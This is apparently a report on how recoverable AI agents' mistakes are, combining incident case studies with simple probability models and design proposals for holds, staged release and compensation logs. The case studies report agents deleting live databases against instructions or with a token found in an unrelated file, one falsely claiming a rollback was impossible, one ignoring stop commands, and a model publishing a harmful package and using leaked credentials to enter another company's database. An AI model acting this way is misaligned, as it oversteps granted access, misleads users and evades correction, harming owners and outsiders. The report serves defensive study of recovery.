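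Labels can also overstate how irreversible an action is. In two of the best-known cases where a company's live database was deleted, the data was recovered, even though such a deletion looks almost impossible to undo.

### The rollback that Replit's agent ruled out

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it ran a command that wiped his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about as many companies.

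Lemkin described the episode in posts on X. When he questioned the agent, it replied that it had deleted the data and that a rollback could not restore it. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had started separating the databases agents use for development from live ones.

Lemkin could have recovered the records the whole time, but the agent had told him that he couldn't. If he had believed it, he might have spent days rebuilding them by hand, and a later rollback could have erased that work. An agent's claim that a repair is impossible is therefore a poor reason not to try one, particularly when trying takes little effort.

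### Two days without a database

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. About 30 hours later, its founder, Jer Crane, published an angry account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the version of Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

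According to Crane, the agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into login details that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume that it assumed only staging used. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway the delete command. Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation.

| Time | What happened |
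|---|---|
| Friday afternoon | The agent deletes the volume |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane contacts Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X |
| Saturday morning | People arrive to collect rental cars, and the rental companies have no record of them |
| During Saturday | Crane helps the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails |
| About 30 hours after the deletion | PocketOS is running on a three-month-old backup, and Railway still can't say whether it can recover the rest |
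| Sunday | Crane and Cooper get in touch, and Railway restores the data within 30 minutes |

The last row comes from Good Morning America (2026), which quotes Crane and reports that Cooper confirmed the half hour. Abdelwahab says the customer got all of its data back, and Tom's Hardware (2026) also describes the recovery as apparently complete. The three months of lost bookings in Crane's widely read post were therefore recovered after about two days.

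Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane created it to add and remove web domains, and he writes that Railway never warned him that it could also delete data. He complains that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower tokens, limited to one workspace or one project, and that this one had access to the whole account. But he concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens mainly limit where a token works, so one for the live project might still have been able to delete the live database.

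Their accounts of the backups differ too. Crane understood from the documentation that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume, so deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. PocketOS did not know that a usable copy still existed.

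Most of the two-day correction time went on finding out whether a copy existed and getting somebody at Railway to restore it. Crane noticed and reported the problem within ten minutes, and the restoration took 30 minutes. It's unclear why the rest took until Sunday, because Crane's first post quotes a reply from Cooper that seems to date from soon after the deletion, while his later post praises Cooper for acting the moment he found out.

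Restoring the backup couldn't undo some effects of the delay. Rental staff had already spent their Saturday searching through emails, and some of their customers had presumably waited at the counter or gone elsewhere. PocketOS had also put its old backup into service, so any booking that a rental company entered there on Saturday was missing from the recovered database, and somebody would have had to combine the two. In the meantime, the payment company Stripe was still billing new subscribers who had no account in the old backup.

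Until that week, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but the same command sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour window to both. Crane, who noticed the deletion within ten minutes, had to reach the chief executive for help, which a customer in the same position would no longer need to do.

### An agent that owned up within minutes

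Another agent wiped a live database in July 2026, and this time it reported the damage itself. Antipov (2026) retells the developer's Reddit post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to a personal website's database, hosted by Supabase, and let the agent run commands and fix problems on its own.

The agent used a tool called Prisma to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma does this using a spare "shadow" database, which it empties first, but the agent gave it the address of the live database. A comparison sounds harmless, so a person asked to approve the command might well have let it through.

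Prisma reset all 22 tables, which had held almost 130 entries about software tools, 21 sets of comparison settings, and the site's users, reviews and likes. It then rebuilt the database structure from outdated instructions that left out the tables for blog posts and access keys, so those two tables no longer existed.

Within minutes, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. Most agents in *CUA-Recovery* did much worse, although an empty database is much easier to notice than a wrong number in a spreadsheet. The command couldn't be undone once it ran, so the agent's quick report didn't help reverse it. The developer recovered some of the data from backups and more from other sources, but had to rebuild and refill the site. Antipov doesn't say how much data was permanently lost.

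### The television season that no agent deleted

On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had erased a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* a month before its premiere. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edited programmes. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reported the same day that many hundreds of days of work were said to be unrecoverable. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about an AI.

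TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent had acted on its own and blamed human error. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that this didn't rule out AI playing some part. Five days after the first report, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4 had investigated and found that a person had deleted the show and that AI wasn't involved. C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* (2026) reports the same denial. TV4 was investigating its own supplier, but a named executive and an investigation are better evidence than anonymous sources, so the case doesn't belong in a list of agents' mistakes.

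The incident is still a useful comparison because Lindqvist said the real problem was a backup that hadn't worked, which would have been just as true if an agent had caused the loss. The raw footage survived, so editors are cutting the season again, and the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027. The new edit will replace the old one rather than restore it, since nobody will make all the same cuts twice.

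### A harmful package on other people's computers

In all of these cases, the damage began with the loss of something belonging to the agent's user or a business partner. In a September assessment, Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which its models got into outsiders' systems during security tests. According to the instructions, the tests had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open.

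In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published three versions of a harmful package on PyPI, the Python package registry. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of those systems leaked login details, which the model used to get into a database at a security company.

By then the effects had reached several owners. Even after the package is removed from the registry, each of the 15 owners has to delete their copy and replace any passwords the package could have read. The security company has to close the access and work out what the model saw, and it can't undo that exposure. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected, but they still have to do this work. Its summary doesn't give times for the installations or the removal, so the speed of the spread is unknown.

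Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so in principle a person or a monitor could have stopped the model partway. But Anthropic found the first three incidents only later, when it searched about 141,000 test transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that the search had missed. By then, about seven months after the incident, the owners of an affected system may have deleted the logs that would show what the intruder did.

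Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. These transcripts come from tests and training, so they can't show how often agents harm outsiders in ordinary use. But searching every record is the best way to find mistakes that nobody noticed at the time.

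### Deletion is not the same as spread

The table compares the five incidents.

| Incident | Who discovered it, and when | Who repaired it | What didn't come back | Main obstacle to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Lemkin; exact time unclear | Lemkin, with a rollback | Apparently little except his time | The agent's false claim that a rollback was impossible |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Crane, within 10 minutes | Railway, after about two days | A weekend's work and some rental companies' business | Nobody had confirmed that a recent backup existed |
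| Supabase, July 2026 | The agent, within minutes | The developer, partly from backups | An unknown part of the data | Incomplete backups |
| Swedish television, October 2026 (no AI involved) | Unclear | Editors, who are recutting the season | The finished edit | A failed backup |
| Harmful package, disclosed July 2026 | Anthropic, in a later search | Each affected owner | The secrecy of whatever the model read | Copies and passwords in outsiders' hands |

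In the first four incidents, the destruction was complete as soon as the command finished. Noticing an hour sooner wouldn't have saved any records. Recovery depended on whether a good copy existed and whether anyone knew about it. These incidents are good evidence for testing backups and keeping them out of an agent's reach, but they provide very little evidence about how quickly a mistake becomes harder to undo as other people use its results.

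The harmful package is the clearest example of spread, because systems kept installing it while it was available. PocketOS is a mixed case, because the deletion didn't grow but its consequences did, as more drivers arrived each hour at counters where staff couldn't find their bookings. If Railway had restored the data on Friday evening, most of Saturday's trouble wouldn't have happened.

Knight Capital's 45 minutes of faulty trading in 2012 is still the best example of a mistake that spread through counterparties and has a clear timeline, but it had nothing to do with AI agents. The lack of a comparable example from agents doesn't mean their mistakes rarely spread. A deleted database has an obvious cause and time, but when an agent quotes the wrong delivery date and a customer buys elsewhere, the company may never connect the two, and there is little to publicize.

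### Why collections of incidents mislead

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* covers 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells data security software, including a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if companies worry about such damage. The cases are still worth considering, but Cyera's commercial interest is a reason to check how it chose them.

Calculating a failure rate from the 188 cases would also require the number of tasks that agents completed safely over the same period. A recovery rate would require a final outcome for each case and a consistent definition of "recovered". PocketOS got its data back but its customers lost business, so whether it counts as a recovery depends on the definition. Anyone using the collection should also check whether it counts several articles about one event as a single case, and whether someone confirmed that an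 agent was responsible, since a list based on the headlines of 14 October would include a Swedish television show.

Collections of publicly reported incidents overstate how often recovery fails, because people rarely write about a mistake they fixed in five minutes. Suppose agents make 1,000 serious mistakes, and their owners repair 900 of them. If 1% of the repaired mistakes and 30% of the unrepaired ones become public, the collection will contain 9 repaired mistakes and 30 unrepaired ones. About 77% of the mistakes in the collection will be unrepaired, compared with 10% of all the mistakes agents made.

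Publicity can also improve the outcome. Crane's post drew wide attention, and Railway's chief executive dealt with the problem personally. In *Database Recovery*, a thread by persone950 on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a live database deleted by mistake, but got an automated reply saying that Railway doesn't recover data lost through users' own actions. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer whose database served a children's science education business in Canada cited the PocketOS case and asked Railway to check its disaster backups in the same way.

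Neither customer blames an agent, and an automated reply isn't a final decision. The technical problems may also have differed, since docrocket-mad erased the contents of a database that still existed, whereas Cursor deleted the whole volume. But the threads suggest that a famous case is a poor guide to the help an ordinary customer can expect. The two effects of publicity work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

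Early reports can also misstate what was lost and how long recovery took. Someone who recorded the PocketOS case from Crane's first post would have entered three months of data as lost. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, knew that the data had come back after two days but still described a 30-hour outage. That figure seems to be how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote the post, not how long the disruption lasted. The article also says that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anthropic only supplied the model. Good Morning America puts the deletion on Saturday, whereas Crane's account and the AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page put it on Friday, and a one-day error matters a great deal if the whole recovery took two days.

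Most of the incident records lack the times needed to measure a recovery window. The PocketOS incident is the best documented of the five, with rough times for the deletion, the first call for help and the restoration. But nobody has published when the first rental company needed a missing booking, which is when the deletion began to affect people outside PocketOS. For the harmful package, the equivalent would be the time of each of the 15 installations. PyPI's logs or the owners' systems may still hold those times, but logs aren't kept indefinitely.

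## How can a realistic recovery window be estimated?

Even without full timings of past incidents, an owner can roughly estimate whether a correction will come in time from how long each effect of a mistake is likely to stay reversible and how long corrections usually take. The simple model below combines the two, using assumed numbers for illustration, and is not a published result.

### Will the correction come in time?

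For each effect of a mistake, a correction succeeds if the correction time, C, is shorter than the recovery window, W.

Suppose corrections take two hours on average. Some take minutes and others most of a day, so the model needs a rule for how they vary. The simplest rule is that somebody is equally likely to finish the correction in any given minute, however long the mistake has already lasted. C then has an exponential distribution, with a rate *d* of 0.5 per hour. If the window has a fixed length *w*, the chance of success is

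1 − exp(−*dw*)

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. For a payment that leaves the bank after 30 minutes, this is 1 − exp(−0.25), or 22%. To raise the chance to 90%, the shop would have to cut its average correction time to 13 minutes.

Many windows have no fixed deadline, because a customer may open an email or a program may read a record at any moment. Suppose such windows last ten hours on average, which gives a closing rate *k* of 0.1 per hour. In any short interval, the correction is five times as likely to finish as the window is to close, so it comes first five times out of six, or 83% of the time. If a mistake has *n* effects with independent windows, any of them could close before the correction. The chance that all the effects are still reversible is

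*d* ÷ (*d* + *k*₁ + … + *k*ₙ)

With five effects, this is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5), or 50%. With fifty, it is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 5), or 9%.

Each of the fifty effects has an 83% chance of still being reversible when the correction comes, so on average about 42 of them can be undone, even though the chance that all fifty can be is only 9%. An owner who needs every effect reversed should plan around the 9%, while one who can accept a few failures should use the average.

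### Windows for different effects

To use the model, an owner needs a recovery window for each effect. In the table, a rule comes from a law or a provider's terms, a measurement comes from observed behaviour, and a judgement is an estimate based on neither.

| Effect | How long the window lasts | Basis | What can end it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure in the shop's own database | Until another program reads it, perhaps minutes | Judgement | A scheduled job |
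| Deleted Railway database volume | 48 hours | Rule | Nothing the customer does by accident, as far as is known |
| New package on npm | 72 hours | Rule | Another package that depends on it |
| Email sent from Gmail | 5 to 30 seconds | Rule | Nothing |
| Unread marketing email | Half of those who open it do so within three to six hours | Measurement | A subject line that seems urgent |
| Email between regular contacts | Half of replies come within 47 minutes | Measurement | People read before they reply |
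| FedNow payment | Seconds to stop it; normally 60 days to ask for it back | Rule | The recipient spends the money |
| ACH payment of the wrong amount | Five banking days | Rule | An empty account |
| US share trade at a clearly wrong price | 30 minutes to ask for cancellation | Rule | A price too close to the market |
| Goods ordered from a supplier | Until dispatch, perhaps a day | Judgement | Goods made to order |
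| Leaked medical details | Until somebody reads them | Judgement | Automatic copying or forwarding |

Most of the rules are upper limits on the useful window, and a shop's customers may be quicker or slower than the people measured.

Some effects have no recovery window, and even one of them makes full recovery impossible. *Repair* fails completely in 42 of the 695 cases in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). In one, Google's Antigravity agent was clearing a single project's cache when it deleted the user's entire drive partition with a command that skips the recycle bin. In another, an agent exploring a booking system removed another person from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place.

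### The lamp order in numbers

Suppose the payment for the 1,000 lamps leaves the bank after 30 minutes, the reordering program reads the stock record after an hour, and the lorry leaves after ten hours. Suppose 200 customers eventually open the email, at the usual pace for marketing emails, and the shop corrects everything at the same moment. The table shows the chance of meeting different goals.

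| Goal | Average correction time of 2 hours | Average correction time of 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the emails before any customer opens one | 1% | 10% |
| Cancel the payment before it leaves | 22% | 86% |
| Correct the stock record before the program reads it | 39% | 98% |
| Reach a particular customer before they open the email | 74% | 96% |
| Cancel the order before the lorry leaves | 99% | Over 99.9% |

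The payment, the stock record and the lorry have fixed deadlines, so a correction that meets the earliest one meets them all. The chance of meeting all three is therefore the chance of meeting the earliest, which is 22%. Multiplying the three percentages would give 9%, which is wrong because all three effects are corrected at the same time.

The chance of recovery depends most on what the owner will accept as a fix. With an average correction time of two hours, the owner has about a 1% chance of fixing everything before anyone reads the promise. If the owner accepts that some customers will read it first (about 52 of the 200, on average), the chance rises to 22%, and the payment becomes the tightest deadline. If the owner would also accept a refund from the supplier instead of a cancelled payment, the chance is 39%. If the shop can also place the second supplier's order again, the lorry is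 the only deadline left and the chance is 99%.

### When the mistake is still spreading

A wrong figure can pass from one program to the next while people are repairing it. Let *n* be the number of affected dependents, *g* the rate at which that number grows, and *c* the number that the shop can repair per hour. Then

d*n*/d*t* = *gn* − *c*

(The *d* in this equation is the usual notation for a rate of change, not the correction rate.) Growth depends on *n* because each affected program can affect others, but repair doesn't because the shop has a limited number of people to do it. Epidemiologists face the same choice when they model treatment. Classical models assume that patients are treated in proportion to their number, but *Backward bifurcation of a disease-severity-structured epidemic model with treatment* (2021) notes that hospitals have a limited number of beds.

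Spread and repair balance when *n* equals *c* ÷ *g*. Repairs reduce *n* when it is below this threshold, but *n* keeps growing despite them when it is above. Suppose *n* doubles every hour without repairs, so *g* is about 0.69, and the shop can repair 20 dependents an hour. The threshold is then about 29. Without repairs, one affected program becomes 29 in about 4.9 hours.

| Repairs begin after | Dependents affected by then | Time needed to finish | Repairs needed |
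|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 8 | 28 minutes | 9 |
| 4 hours | 16 | 1 hour 10 minutes | 23 |
| 4.5 hours | 23 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 44 |
| 5 hours | 32 | The shop never finishes | No limit |

A shop that starts repairs after five hours without stopping the spread would go from 32 affected dependents to about 130 over the next five hours. If it stopped the spread first, it could repair all 32 in 1 hour 36 minutes. Even if containment took an hour and the number doubled to 64, repairs would take only another 3 hours 12 minutes.

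Repairing straight away is sometimes faster than containing the mistake first. With 16 dependents affected, the shop can finish in 70 minutes by repairing immediately. Containing first would bring the total to 2 hours 36 minutes if containment took an hour, but only 56 minutes if it took five minutes. The shop rarely knows how many dependents there are, though, so containing first is the safer default. If containment turns out to be unnecessary, the shop loses an hour or two, but if it wrongly assumes that it is below the threshold, it may never catch up.

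Slowing the spread also gains more time than adding staff. If the shop doubles its repair rate to 40 an hour, the threshold rises to 58, and the mistake reaches it only an hour later. If the shop instead slows the spread so that *n* doubles every two hours, the threshold is also 58, but the mistake takes 11.7 hours to reach it.

Often the first step is to contain the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an alignment director at Meta whose OpenClaw agent began deleting her Gmail inbox. It ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone, and it had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the process.

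Epidemic models suggest that a threshold like this can be hard to notice in advance. In simulations from *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*, testing and contact tracing suppressed an outbreak in which each patient would otherwise have infected 2.3 others. When that number was 2.7, tests ran out and about half the population eventually caught the disease. In simulations from *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, cases grew slowly for about 100 days, then rose steeply once they exceeded the capacity for tracing. A shop whose repairs seem to be almost keeping up may likewise be close to losing control.

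In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) directly measured how an error spreads among agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice in the instructions of the first agent in a team and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In their fitted model, an agent that held the error had a 37% to 92% chance per round of passing it to a given teammate, depending on how the team was connected, and at most a 2.5% chance of dropping it. In five of the six agent frameworks tested, every agent came to rely on the notice. These rates probably overstate how readily ordinary mistakes spread, because the notice was in the first agent's instructions, which agents tend to trust.

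The growth stopped once every agent had the error, but the equation above doesn't include this limit. The equation also treats all dependents alike. In one framework, however, an error that started with the supervising agent reached the whole team, while one that started with a worker reached only 9.7% of it.

### What studies of agents have measured

The closest thing to a published recovery window for agents is the one-step median that Zhao and colleagues found in failed coding runs, but the spread around it matters more. The window closed immediately in 39% of the runs, lasted at least three steps in 44%, and lasted more than ten in 20%. If every window had a 39% chance of closing at each step, only 23% would last at least three steps and 0.4% more than ten. The model's constant closing rate therefore fits these runs badly, and they look more like a mixture of mistakes that become permanent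 immediately and mistakes that stay fixable for a long time.

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, found an even sharper divide. They took 30 errors that agents had made in simulated software and looked for when each became uncorrectable. They counted an error as correctable only if they had carried out a repair, and as uncorrectable only if the software's code ruled out any repair. Nine errors became uncorrectable with the mistaken action, 14 were still correctable at the end of the run, and the other seven were unclear. No error was shown to become uncorrectable between those two points. But nobody else was using the simulated software, so no outsider could close a recovery window by relying on the result.

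Their standard for correction was also strict. In one case, a user asked an agent to add a company to a watchlist, but the agent bought a share instead. The software could cancel the order but not remove it from the records, so the mistake counted as uncorrectable from the start. A user who only wanted the order cancelled would have had a longer recovery window.

An average window is misleading for such a mixture. Suppose half of all windows close immediately and the rest last 20 hours on average. The overall average is ten hours. If correction takes two hours on average, the chance of success is 45%, not the 83% calculated from the overall average.

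An error may also go uncorrected while the recovery window is still open. Dokme and colleagues tested models on 37 errors with a known fix. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 32% of runs without a repair plan and 54% with one. In one test environment, agents with a repair plan corrected the error in 84 runs but later undid the correction in 13 of them.

### Do corrections arrive at a constant rate?

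*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in runs by older models. Without help, the agents corrected 55% of their errors in computer tasks and 33% in web tasks. These results are much better than those in *CUA-Recovery*, partly because *When to Intervene?* counted every slip, such as typing into the wrong box, while *CUA-Recovery* used only errors that had made a run fail.

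When agents corrected an error in a computer task, they took a median of two steps, but the slowest correction took 78. If the chance of correction were the same at every step, with the same median, the slowest of the 600 timed corrections would have taken about 20 steps. So an error that has already lasted a long time is probably a hard one, and is less likely than a new error to be corrected at the next step. The errors that agents never correct matter even more. If an agent ever corrects only 55% of its errors, the 83% chance for one effect falls to 46%.

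The constant rate also overstates the chance of a very quick correction. The four parts of the correction time follow one another, so all four have to go unusually fast for the total to be short. If each takes 30 minutes on average, the total still averages two hours, but the chance of finishing within 30 minutes is only 2%, compared with 22% in the simple model. For a single window that lasts ten hours on average, the chance of finishing in time falls only from 83% to 82%. The simple model is therefore least reliable for short deadlines such as the payment's.

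Time of day can make the estimate meaningless. If the agent orders the lamps at 6 p.m., the lorry leaves at 7 a.m. and the owner first looks at 8 a.m., the owner has no chance of stopping the lorry, but the formula gives a 99.8% chance.

An owner with records of past mistakes can avoid most of these problems by counting how many were corrected in time. If the shop corrected 3 of its last 20 mistakes within 30 minutes, its estimated chance of meeting a 30-minute deadline is 15%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The 20 have to include mistakes that nobody ever corrected, or the estimate will be too high.

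### Windows that close together, and unequal harm

The formula for several effects assumes that their windows close independently, but one event often closes many at once, as when a lorry leaves with 50 customers' parcels. If all 50 windows always closed together, they would behave like a single window, and the chance of undoing all 50 effects would be 83% instead of 9%. Most real cases probably fall between these figures.

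The correction time can also depend on the windows. A mistake that reaches many customers may produce complaints within minutes, so the owner notices it sooner. A subtly wrong figure can take longer to notice, even though other programs can easily use it in the meantime. An owner who combines an average window with an average correction time misses both possibilities.

Counting effects also treats each as equally harmful. Suppose the cancelled order with the second supplier costs the shop $1,000 and each disappointed customer costs it $5. The order then matters as much as 200 disappointed customers. For each effect, an owner can multiply the harm by the chance that its window closes before the correction, then add up the results. The total is the expected loss, even if the windows aren't independent.

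Partial repair sometimes helps very little. In the runs that Duan and colleagues studied, agents completed 60% of tasks when they corrected all their errors, 18% when they corrected some, and 21% when they corrected none. For tasks like these, the recovery window should be estimated from the chance of correcting every error.

### Many mistakes in one run

Wang and colleagues include a small model of how an agent may make several mistakes on a long task. A run is either clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, while a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly and a chance *r* of recovering. About 10% of runs avoid failure for 100 steps if *r* is zero, compared with about 60% if *r* is 25%.

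With *r* at 25%, recovery is five times as likely as failure at each contaminated step, so the agent recovers from any one error 83% of the time. Both figures match those for the single effect with a ten-hour window. But a run of 100 steps typically contains two or three errors, and each has a one in six chance of ending the run. An agent that would probably recover from any one error can therefore still be unlikely to finish a long task safely.

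Wang and colleagues chose these rates for illustration. They couldn't have estimated real rates for outside effects from the 95 failed runs in their study, because in 92 of them no action touched a shared or third-party system.

The model also has no direct route from clean to failed, so it leaves out mistakes that are immediately irreversible. If each clean step also had a 0.5% chance of such a mistake and *r* stayed at 25%, the share of runs that avoid failure for 100 steps would drop from 64% to 40%. Even if the agent recovered instantly from every other error, nearly 40% of runs would still fail.

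## Which designs keep correction possible, and at what cost?

An owner who can't prevent every mistake can still keep more of them correctable. They can lengthen the recovery window by delaying an effect or limiting who can depend on it, and shorten the correction time by keeping good records and preparing the repair in advance. All of these measures have drawbacks, even when the agent makes no mistakes.

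| What the design changes | In the lamp order | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| When an effect is released | The order waits two hours before it goes to the supplier | Correct orders wait too |
| Who can depend on it | The agent emails 10 customers before the other 290 | Most customers hear later |
| What the system records | One task number appears on the order, the payment and the emails | Every program has to store and pass on the number |
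| Which compensation is ready | The agent saves the supplier's cancellation terms and deadline | Work on repairs that the shop will rarely need |

### One order, from draft to compensation log

Suppose the shop uses all four designs. The agent's order for 1,000 lamps then goes through five stages:

1. The agent writes the order, the payment, the stock change and the emails as drafts. The reordering program can't read them, so deleting them at this stage restores everything exactly.
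2. A program compares the drafts with past orders. It flags the quantity, because the shop usually buys 100 lamps, and asks the owner. Suppose the owner approves the order without reading the number.
3. The order waits for two hours. The owner's phone shows "1,000 lamps, $20,000" with a button to cancel.
4. The software places the order, then makes the payment, then updates the stock record and sends the emails.
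5. For each effect, a compensation log records what happened, what would offset it and by when. One entry might read "Order 5512: cancel on the supplier's website before 7 a.m., no fee".

The shop also has to decide what happens if nobody responds during the hold. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a deferred action can be rolled back when it times out. That seems right for an order ten times the usual size, but an ordinary order could go ahead by default.

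The model used earlier gives a rough idea of what the hold achieves. With an average correction time of two hours, the shop had a 22% chance of stopping a payment that left after 30 minutes. A two-hour hold extends the window to two and a half hours and raises the chance to 71%:

1 − exp(−0.5 × 2.5) ≈ 0.71

This assumes somebody can notice the mistake during the hold. If the owner would notice only when the supplier's invoice arrives, the hold delays the invoice along with the payment, so the chance stays at 22%. The summary on the owner's phone is therefore as important as the hold.

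The value of the hold depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose one order in 200 is a mistake, and each mistaken payment that gets through costs the shop $4,000. The hold stops an extra 49% of these payments, which saves about $10 per order on average, so the shop should use it if a two-hour delay costs less than that. The delay probably costs nothing on an order for desk lamps, but an order for concert tickets that sell out in minutes could fall through, so the length of the hold should vary with the action.

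### Releasing to a few people first

The shop can also limit the damage by sending the emails in stages. Suppose the agent writes to 10 customers immediately, 50 more after two hours and the last 240 after six hours, and stops when somebody corrects the mistake. If corrections take two hours on average, the expected number of customers who receive the false promise is

10 + 50 × exp(−1) + 240 × exp(−3) ≈ 40

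Without stages, all 300 would receive it. The price is that most customers hear about their lamp six hours later.

The true number could be higher than 40 if the owner relies on complaints to find mistakes, because 10 customers will produce fewer complaints than 300. Someone should check the first batch rather than wait for complaints. The shop could also split the purchase, taking 100 lamps now and confirming the other 900 a week later, but it might lose a bulk discount.

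### Tracing what a task touched

After a mistake, someone has to find everything the agent changed. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier and passing it to every system the task touches. To abort the task, the software that coordinates the agents looks up the identifier and reverts each change, restoring a saved version where one exists and otherwise taking a compensating action. The identifier also helps the software avoid reverting other agents' changes.

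In the lamp case, this would quickly find the order, the payment, the stock change and the emails. It would not by itself find the order that the reordering program cancelled with the second supplier, because the cancellation was a separate task. Finding that would also require the reordering program to record which task had written the stock figure it read. What the supplier and the customers did is even harder to trace, because the shop can put a task number on an email but can't make anyone record what they did after reading it.

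*Tracking State Footprints*, a research agenda, leaves open whether to abort a whole task or single steps, and when to let the agent repair its own work instead.

### Systems that compensate for an agent

Researchers have paid much less attention to undoing agents' work than to helping agents remember it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 (6%) exposed any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information.

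Even the 27 include three different abilities: correcting the agent's own stored facts, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues say the last is rarer still. They describe their collection as a map of the field rather than a complete census, and it can't show how many commercial products offer undo.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the saga, which pairs each step with a compensating step, to teams of agents. In its travel example, a language model drafts an itinerary and the user approves it. The software then pairs each booking with a cancellation and records which bookings depend on which. If a hotel booking fails, the software uses these records to cancel the affected bookings and replans that part of the trip. Separate agents check the plan, and each is given only a small amount of information because a model with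 a long history tends to lose track of constraints.

In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested four models on scheduling problems, two of which included an unexpected disruption. In one, friends travelling to a wedding learn at 1 p.m. that an accident has tripled travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had one friend leaving for the airport just after 1 p.m., although he had already arrived there at 12:40. Their system, SagaLLM, prevents this by keeping completed actions in a log that later plans can't change.

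Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the alert correctly, although they also describe OpenAI's o1 finding a workable schedule. They give worked examples without success rates, and the problems involved schedules, not real bookings. The tests are therefore better evidence about consistent planning than about compensation.

STRATUS repairs faults in running systems. Kang, Cho and colleagues explain in *POLAR* (2026) that it divides a repair into limited transactions and makes a checkpoint for each. An undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken, and STRATUS keeps or reverses each transaction based on a severity score. This design suits faults that software can measure, such as a rise in failed requests. But the lamp order wouldn't raise a severity score based on technical errors, because every program involved worked correctly.

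Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, took recovery out of the language model's hands as far as possible. RAC sits between the agent and its tools and logs every call. When a call fails, it does the following:

1. It tries the call again, if the fault looks temporary.
2. It asks a language model for another tool that could do the same job.
3. If that fails too, it works out from the log which actions depended on which, and compensates for all of them, starting with the latest.
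4. It tells the agent what it has done, so that the agent can plan from there.

To cancel a flight, for example, RAC needs the information that "cancel flight" reverses "book flight" and requires the confirmation number. A developer can supply this in the agent's settings or the tool's description. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to infer it.

RAC succeeded in 97%, 100% and 99% of runs on customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, compared with 82%, 90% and 45% for an ordinary agent. A run could count as a success if the agent handed the case to a person and left no side effects. SagaLLM did about as well as RAC. Perera and colleagues then added three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

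| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily, and trying again works | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines break down permanently, and the agent must give up cleanly | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, and the agent must cancel the other two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Three runs per task are too few for firm conclusions. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, the ordinary agent handled the permanent breakdown every time, but no system, including RAC, succeeded at the flight task. SagaLLM's published code failed when Perera and colleagues ran it, so they compared RAC with a version they had partly rebuilt. Three of the four researchers work at WSO2, the company that released RAC.

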